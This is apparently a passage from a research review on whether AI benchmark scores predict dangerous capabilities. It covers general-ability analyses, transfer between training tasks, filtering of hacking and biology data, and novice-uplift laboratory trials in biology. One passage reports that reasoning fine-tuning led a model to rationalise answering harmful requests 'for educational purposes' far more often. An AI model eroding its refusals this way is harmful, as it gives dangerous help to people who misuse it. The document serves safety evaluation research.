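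The figures of 77% and 81% are also too optimistic as a guide to an untested dangerous capability. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the predictors. Zhu did not run the harder and more relevant test of hiding all four at once. The method also needed the hidden benchmark's scores for most of the models before it could predict the rest, and no such scores exist for a dangerous task that no model has attempted.

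### General ability and what lies beneath it

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual answers, rather than benchmark scores, from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including a one-factor model, in which every answer depends on the same general ability, and a model with a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark. They preferred an extension of the one-factor model in which each answer also depends on an ability specific to its benchmark.

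General ability rose reliably with model size, but most benchmark-specific abilities hardly rose, with the main exception being the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark. The specific abilities depended more on how developers had trained the models. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did much better on the ability specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on the one specific to a test of informal reasoning. A company can therefore change a model's specific abilities in ways that an index based mostly on general ability would not show.

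The results are also a problem for anyone who wants to test each skill separately. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Some questions on different benchmarks evidently have more in common than you would expect from their labels, so the benchmarks do not each measure a separate skill.

They also ranked the models by general ability and compared this ranking with the leaderboard. The two rankings were similar overall, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general ability. Decisions about dangerous capabilities usually concern the very best models, where the two rankings agreed least.

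Many entries in these studies' large samples of open models are variants or mixtures of a few original models, so they resemble each other regardless of how abilities are related. Thousands of entries may therefore provide no more independent evidence than a much smaller number of separately trained models.

The choice of tests also matters. A general factor might look stronger than it is if most of the tests used to find it involve reading and writing text. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in ordinary benchmarks, but scores on their picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with an average of ordinary benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this doesn't prove that the picture test measures a separate skill.

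### Dangerous capabilities are mostly missing from the data

None of these analyses includes a broad set of dangerous-capability tests. Ren and colleagues found strong correlations between general capability and knowledge about weapons, but they used unadjusted scores, so some of the relationship could come from larger and newer models knowing more about everything.

*FUSE* (2026) provides a rare data set on dangerous subjects. It scored 12 models on their knowledge of biology and chemistry, their defences against harmful requests, and the severity of their harmful answers. The rank correlations between these three scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, even before adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the study could not establish whether any of the three were related. It also does not show whether one dangerous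 skill predicts another, because only the first score measures what a model knows.

Tests of how models behave agree with each other less than tests of what they can do. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that Desai and colleagues examined 56 capability and safety benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. In another study, which tested six models' tendency to manipulate people in six settings, a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another (an average correlation of 0.055). Six models is a very small sample, though, and the study measured their tendency to manipulate people rather than their ability to do so.

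Persuasion also shows that a dangerous skill can seem to depend on general ability more than it does. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* also describes a large study of people's responses in which larger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic. A weak model that can't follow instructions will fail both a persuasion test and a mathematics test. Among models that all follow instructions well, the two scores might be only weakly correlated. Correlations across a set with many weak models could therefore overstate how well a general score separates the leading ones.

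Even a perfect correlation between a hacking benchmark and a general index would show only that one test predicts another. These data don't connect either test to a successful attack. The economic benchmarks come closest to real work, but they are also tests with their own scoring rules.

### What data would settle the matter

Researchers would need to give ordinary benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests to many separately trained models, and compare each model only with others released within a few months of it. They would have to use versions that refuse less, because otherwise a low score might mean only that the model declined to answer. Every model would have to take every test. In *The Price of Intelligence*, different models had taken different benchmarks, so Zhu could not run a factor analysis on what remained after accounting for general capability.

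Answering this question requires many models. If the correlation in a sample of 20 models is 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87, which includes values consistent with either view. With 100 models, it runs from 0.58 to 0.79. Developers don't release 100 separately trained leading models in a few months, so researchers would have to combine several periods after subtracting each period's average from its scores. They should also include some specialized models, such as ones trained heavily on biology, because the two views disagree most about those.

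Researchers could then hide all the dangerous-capability results at once and predict them from ordinary benchmarks. If these predictions were much better than ones based on release date and size, and stayed accurate for the specialized models, a general index would be a sound way to decide which models need closer testing. If release date and size predicted the results just as well, the index would add little, and testers would have to measure each dangerous capability directly. To learn whether any of the scores matter outside a test, researchers would also need to put some of the same models into trials with people or realistic simulated attacks, and check whether the models that score higher make more difference.

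## Does training an AI model on one kind of task improve others?

Scores on two tests can be correlated across models even if training on one does nothing for the other. Researchers test whether gains spread by training one model further on a single kind of task and comparing its scores on other tasks before and after. Several groups have done this since 2025 and found that training on mathematics usually improves programming and often helps with science questions. It helps much less with unusual logic puzzles, questions that depend on specialist facts, and open-ended conversation.

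### From mathematics to other subjects

Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in answering questions. Researchers then train it in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and becomes more likely to write the kind that earn a reward. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

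Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions, including the reasoning, and another received a reward for each right answer. The table gives scores in per cent.

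| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

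Both copies got much better at mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved by 11 points at programming and got no worse at other tasks, while the copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested more than 20 existing models.

Some of these changes are too large to be changes in ability alone. Guessing on a yes-or-no test like HaluEval would get about half the answers right, so a model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program can read. The planning score may have jumped because the model started giving answers in a form the program can read.

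In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training a small model on counterexamples to theorems raised its score on one mathematics test from 13% to 65%. On a set of school-level problems, where the untrained model already presented its answers correctly, the score rose only from 83% to 88%. Imitation alone left the school-level score at 82%, so the gain there came from reinforcement learning.

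### Why the training method matters

Imitation trains a model to produce text like another model's, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does some of the time. Huan and colleagues measured how much each method changed the model's next-word predictions, where 0 means no change. On instruction-following prompts, the figure was 0.283 for one of the imitation copies and 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning copy.

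The models were also asked to write a resignation email. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 of the words in the model's answer, while imitation had changed 158. The copy trained by imitation had become more likely to write words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for solving an equation but not for writing a resignation email.

But imitation can also produce broad gains if it continues long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the weak transfer by training the same base model once on about 20,000 mathematics solutions. When they trained it on the solutions eight times, scores on several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting points. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and science from 44.1% to 63.3%. Even with the same number of training steps, 2,500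 solutions repeated eight times gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for 20,000 solutions seen once.

The content of the training text mattered less than you might expect. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained another copy on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its science score rose by nine points. A copy trained on mathematics solutions without the trial and error that led to them scored only 17.0% on the competition problems. The Countdown copy had evidently learned to try something, check it and go back if it failed. Singley and Anderson proposed that abstract shared rules of this kind explain transfer in people.

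The same training also weakened the model's refusals. After it was trained to imitate long mathematical reasoning, its reasoning often included justifications for answering harmful requests, for instance that the answer was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3% before training. The training had mostly made the model more likely to give information it already had, but a tester who counted harmful answers before and after might conclude that training on mathematics had added to its knowledge of weapons.

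How far gains spread therefore depends on more than whether a model is trained by reinforcement learning or imitation. In a comparison with the same problems and number of updates, Ren, Wang and colleagues even got better results on five reasoning tests from imitation than from reinforcement learning, although the two methods used different amounts of computation. The length of training, the quality of the solutions and the model itself also matter. The same training that gave the 14-billion-parameter model broad gains did little or nothing for one with 1.7 billion.

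### Where the gains stop

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems each. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

| Training problems | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
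|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Almost any training raised the model's mathematics score, and training on logic problems about liars and truth-tellers raised it nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But only logic training made the model good at the logic test, where it scored 97.7%. The logic-trained copy gained just 3.4 points on puzzles, even though they also require logical reasoning.

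Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already read a lot of mathematics, so any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability. They suggest it had seen few problems like those in the logic and puzzle tests. If so, much of the apparent transfer to mathematics is elicitation of an ability the model already had. The starting scores also suggest elicitation. Each question on the science test has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, yet the untrained model scored about 10% and the copy trained on mathematics only 19.6%. That copy may simply have learned to give an answer more often.

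Training on a second subject can also reduce the gain from the first. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%.

Specialist knowledge seems to be another limit, since rewarding a model for correct algebra doesn't teach it medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that had undergone reinforcement learning with the versions they started from. Those trained on mathematics or programming gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on questions about fields such as medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, and none improved significantly outside its own field.

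Hu and colleagues concluded that larger models are no better at carrying gains from one kind of task to others, which conflicts with what Ren, Wang and colleagues found. The data from Hu and colleagues are erratic. In one family of models trained on programming, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 23 points on tasks outside programming, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24. Ren, Wang and colleagues have better evidence because they gave models of four sizes identical training. But they only tested training by imitation, and size could have a different effect in reinforcement learning.

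### Removing dangerous material

When a developer removes material about a dangerous skill from training, the model should still acquire the skill if it follows from general ability, but should be worse at it if it depends on specific knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered dual-use material, which can serve both legitimate research and weapons work, out of the text used to train language models. They concluded that filtering builds in safeguards that resist tampering, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download them and train them further. If a model could work out the missing biology from its other knowledge, or recover it with a little extra training, the safeguard would not withstand tampering. The result therefore supports the view that this knowledge is specific.

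A filtered model's low score on questions answered from memory is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than that it couldn't use that knowledge if given it. A model with good general reasoning might do a lot with a missing fact once someone pastes it into a prompt or gives the model a search tool. The score would then underestimate how much the model could help a person who has the right documents.

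The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. It removed material related to cyberattacks from training before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the company removed the material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks while trying to preserve general programming skill. Moonshot's in-house test measures whether a model can exploit real software flaws.

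| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The figures suggest that the total gain of 57 points has both a general part and a part specific to hacking material. About 48 points survived the cuts and 9.5 did not, though these numbers may not measure the two parts exactly. A model can become far better at exploiting flaws even while its developer tries to keep hacking out of its training, and hacking material still adds to the gain.

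But the sizes of the two parts are unreliable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and had much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, so the 48 points combine the effects of everything that changed. Some of the training tasks may have involved finding and fixing bugs, which is close to hacking even if no filter would label it that way. The shared base may also have learned about attacks before Moonshot began filtering, in which case the released model still had some of the specific knowledge.

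The 9.5 points come from a closer comparison, but they measure what hacking material adds to an already strong model with little room to improve. The same material might have added far more to K3. How large the effect looks also depends on the measure. Removing the material reduced the gain in points by a sixth but doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

K3's low score probably did reflect limited skill. In a joint British and American government test, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but on average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The best American models reached 28.5.

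To get a controlled estimate, Moonshot would have to train four versions of the model, with and without the extra general training, and with hacking material either kept in the starting text or filtered out. Comparing them would show how much each ingredient adds alone and whether the two reinforce each other. Running ordinary programming tests on all four would also show whether the filter had removed hacking skill in particular or damaged programming in general.

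### From checkable tasks to open-ended work

The experiments bear on a larger disagreement about how AI will learn to do practical work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discussed whether training on games, code and simulations could prepare a model for messy tasks such as booking travel. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected that AI agents would often have to learn inside real organizations, which takes time and requires people to put up with mistakes. Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, worried that companies would build a flexible system almost entirely through simulations and internal use, and that its abilities would surprise everyone else when they released it.

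Narayanan and Cotra agreed on what evidence would help. Narayanan said that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. He would also find it very convincing if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if the agent were slow and expensive. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can't easily test for transfer because they don't know what companies have trained their models on.

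A related question is whether a model that becomes superhuman in one narrow field can apply what it learned there to other fields. Suppose a model writes faster code for graphics chips than any person can. At one extreme, this skill is separate from the model's other abilities, which remain ordinary, and a small, generally weak model could have it too. At the other extreme, the model has learned strategies that it can apply to a very different field after a little practice, as a gifted engineer might.

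The logic result in Yang and colleagues' experiment looks more like the attached tool, since a small model scored almost perfectly but improved little on other puzzles. The Countdown result looks more like a reusable strategy. Both kinds of learning occur, and stronger base models seem to learn reusable strategies more often. Neither experiment involved a superhuman skill, so they are weak evidence about what would happen at that level.

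In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If gains on checkable tasks carried over fully to open-ended ones, we would not expect the gap to grow. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems or open-ended conversation. The reward came either from a program that checked answers or from a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

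| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation much less than training on conversation did. More checkable problems didn't close this difference. An existing model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 on the conversation test. If developers put most of their effort into tasks that a program can score, this asymmetry would produce the kind of gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe.

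Conversation is only one kind of open-ended task, and another AI model judged the answers partly on qualities such as tone. Planning an experiment for several months is very different from conversation, and measurements of AI on real research are better evidence about that kind of work. Transfer to mathematics may also stop being easy near the limit of a model's ability. On recent competition problems, the hardest in the study, training on mathematics raised the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, and training on conversation raised it to 11.7%.

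A model can also do poorly on an open-ended task because it doesn't use an ability it has. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on simulated conversations in which another AI model played a person who needed emotional support. On a ten-point scale for withholding advice when appropriate, GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower than GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score by 3.5 points. Better instructions may therefore close some of the gap on open-ended tasks.

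### What to conclude from a sharp gain on one test

Suppose a new model scores 30 points higher than its predecessor on a test of finding software flaws. To interpret the gain, a tester most needs to know what the developer changed. If the developer trained the model on very similar problems, the gain may be nearly as narrow as the one in logic, and the tester shouldn't raise estimates of other dangerous skills by much. If the gain came from broad reinforcement learning on a strong base model, related skills have probably improved too, including ones the developer never meant to teach. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reason not to assume that a model is safe because its developer left out the dangerous material.

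Testers who don't know how a model was changed can learn something from which test scores rose. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, every kind of training raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points, so testers who saw only that rise could have inferred little about whether the model had improved at logic. If they had seen the logic score jump to 98%, they could have worked out almost exactly what the training had been. Tests that respond to every kind of training are good for detecting that a model has changed, but tests that respond only to training in their own subject are better for finding out how.

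The next step is to run a few tests that each differ from the first in one respect. For the software-flaw test, one variant could require the same kind of search in unfamiliar programs, and another could require the same security knowledge but no search. A gain on only the first variant would suggest a better general procedure, and the reverse would suggest new knowledge. Testers should also rerun the old model with clear instructions about the answer format and with its refusals reduced, because a model that starts answering properly can seem to have suddenly learned something.

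A sharp improvement in a model's mathematics or programming is a reason to test how well it uses technical biology documents that testers give it, even if its score on biology questions answered from memory hasn't changed. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that better reasoning won't give a model facts it lacks, but a person seeking help may already have the facts and need the model to reason about them.

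## Do biology tests predict what people can do in a laboratory?

Biology offers the most direct comparison so far between AI models' test scores and what people achieve with the models' help, and in that comparison high scores did not predict beginners' success in the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about solving problems in laboratory work with viruses, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties. That summer, 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and those who could use o3 and similar models completed the main tasks no more often than those who had only the internet.

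*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts averaged 22%, so beating them didn't take a high score. Test-takers have to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so a pure guess is right at most one time in 16. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. A virologist with a real problem could spend a week on it and ask colleagues for help.

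While models did worse than experts on such tests, developers could treat the scores as evidence that a model was safe. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), argues that the scores stopped being useful evidence once models outscored the experts, because a high score doesn't show that a model can guide a beginner through the work.

### Two trials of the same generation of models

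Two trials published in February 2026 compared novices who could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues gave participants questions and coding tasks to do at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested participants in a real laboratory.

| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
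|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Tasks from eight benchmarks | Five hands-on tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Main result without AI | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Main result with AI | Just over 17% correct | 5.2% completed the core tasks |

In the computer trial, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. The two figures differ because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

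On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised the novices' average from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3%, while the models scored 49.2%.

These results come from only 57 people. Ten participants without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than most beginners would.

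AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Every participant was given the key scientific paper, but the models were not, so the task was mainly to interpret it. This is weak evidence because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help. Still, it suggests that some of AI's advantage on the other tasks came from finding information the novices didn't have.

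### What happened in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones. Nobody taught them any techniques beyond safety procedures. The researchers who judged their samples didn't know which group each person was in. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus in the trial doesn't cause disease.

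*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the share of each group that completed each task. The three core tasks represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
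| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often, about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It reached significance among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without (P = 0.025), but that isn't strong evidence either. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, so even if AI made no difference to any of them, there would be almost a one in five chance of at least one P value below 0.05. Leaving out people who dropped out can also make two randomly chosen groups less comparable.

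After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. The factor of 1.4 is the fair one to compare with the factor of about 3.5 in the computer trial. AI probably helped in both trials, but much less in the laboratory.

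Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks other than measuring liquids into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A few people who start sooner can therefore put their group ahead at every step. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task put the probability that AI helped between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

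### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial rules out a gain of 15 percentage points, because the interval for the difference between the groups extends only to 6.9 points in AI's favour. It doesn't rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25, because so few people succeeded without AI that even more than doubling the success rate would add only a few points. The result should reassure anyone who feared that a quarter of beginners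 could do this work with the AI models of mid-2025, but it gives little evidence about whether AI doubles the small number who can.

Because success was so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI had no effect.

The same people tended to succeed at different tasks. In the two groups together, 26 people assembled the DNA correctly and 23 produced the virus. If the two had been unrelated, about four people would have done both, but at least nine did. Scores on a short reasoning test, a version of Raven's matrices, also predicted who would succeed at growing cells, as the general view would lead one to expect of people. Each additional standard deviation in score went with nearly double the odds of success (95% interval for the odds ratio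 1.24 to 2.94). Earlier experience of biology made no visible difference, but the trial admitted only beginners, so their experience varied little, which would hide most of its effect.

### Why good answers didn't become good experiments

The trial's results only partly support the idea that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing and watching and find hard to put into words. Many people took the trial as proof of this idea. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits, because videos can show techniques, such as handling a flask, that a chatbot can only describe. The results for the separate tasks fit less well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty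 lies in choices that people make at a computer.

Poor use of the models is another possible cause. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although sharing one is an obvious way to get help with a struggling cell culture. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. That comparison is too imprecise to settle much, because its interval includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit.

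The computer trial is better evidence that novices used the models poorly. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as much as the models did alone, and a lack of hands-on skill can't explain that gap. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and a beginner often can't easily tell which of two confident answers is right. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

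But deferring to a model helps only when its advice is good, and in the laboratory it often wasn't. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report a reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, and the think tank RAND. The researchers reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work. These choices require only a computer, so the models should have been good at them.

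The original analysis seemed to show that the hands-on work was the obstacle. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 counted as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA that happened to include the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method.

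| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 29 people who could have succeeded in the laboratory, 12 (41%) did. On the logarithmic measure that SaferAI uses to find bottlenecks in attacks, the choices made before the laboratory work account for about 45% of the difficulty and the laboratory work for about 55%.

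If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit. Some of the wrong choices also arose because participants gave the models too little information.

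Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore show a larger benefit. It is hard to predict how much larger, because even the people who made the right choices failed more often than they succeeded.

The reanalysis also suggests that a computer test could have predicted some of the laboratory result. This would have been impossible if tacit knowledge had been the whole explanation, but the models were also recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. A test could have revealed that error by giving them the full list of pieces and the kind of vague question that a beginner asks. The Virology Capabilities Test instead uses questions written by experts in technical language, with the right answers already among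 the options. Hong and colleagues had even chosen the models partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA.

A score for a single step can be as misleading as a score for a whole benchmark if people can pass the step without getting closer to the goal. For example, one of the 22 steps in the trial was "Requested the correct materials", and a person could pass it by requesting far more than they needed.

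### Are novices the wrong people to study?

Critics of the laboratory trial object that its participants had little in common with anyone likely to attempt an attack. Most were undergraduates, the researchers paid them by the hour, and they weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker would work harder and might already have some training. People with training ask better questions and are more likely to notice bad advice, so they might get further with AI even if beginners have more to learn from it.

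Results from skilled work partly support this objection. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Novices in the trial's AI group could use GPT-5 for the last two weeks, but they still did no better than the internet group at the DNA task. A better design helps someone who can carry it out much more than someone who is still learning to keep samples clean. But the effect on ordinary research seems smaller than OpenAI's figure might suggest. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

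Novices are still worth studying because there are so many of them that even a small increase in the share who can do such work could add many capable people. The trial also gave the first good estimate of how many beginners succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. But its results shouldn't reassure anyone about trained people. The trial researcher who wrote for METR calls for trials with teams of experts, and warns that they will be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and work on dangerous subjects needs close supervision.

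Developers have begun to involve experts in other ways. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on its pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading pandemic specialists tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that it was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts creatively.

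The exercise is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't measure how much the model helps an expert, because nobody did the same work without AI for comparison. OpenAI had also asked the specialists to use short, open-ended prompts, to imitate someone without specialized knowledge at an early stage of planning. An expert who asked detailed questions might have got more from the model.

In another test in the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further instructions. This test covers far more of laboratory work than a set of questions does, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

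### Tests that look more like laboratory work

Newer benchmarks are designed to cover parts of laboratory work that older ones left out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. Older tests often use images selected for scientific papers, which tend to be clear, whereas real laboratory work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting results. Five months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* had criticized tests of isolated skills on similar grounds.

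*LAB-Bench*, the source of the questions about assembling DNA, also has a successor. *LABBench2* (2026) asks for a complete plan, including every step and material, whereas the original asked questions about a plan. In other questions, an expert has planted an error in a written procedure, and the model must find the error that explains a failed result. This task is closer to real work than a quiz is, although a real failure may have several causes, or a cause that isn't in the written procedure.

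Models do much worse on complete plans than their scores on older tests suggest. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 30.6%, and 27% of its attempts to write a full procedure passed. Most failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check. They rarely came from missing basic knowledge.

With ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra solved only 36 of the 50 tasks (72%) at least once. If every attempt at every task had an independent 27% chance of passing, it would be expected to solve about 96% of them. When one of the ten plans is good, someone still has to identify it. An expert might be able to do that by reading the plans, but a novice might have to try each one in the laboratory and lose weeks on every failure.

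In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether models can choose the next step in laboratory work. Their company, Gamow Labs, built 20 tasks from the records of real laboratories. In each task, the model sees only what the scientists knew at the time. The researchers then compare its choice with what the laboratory decided, using 20 to 22 criteria per task.

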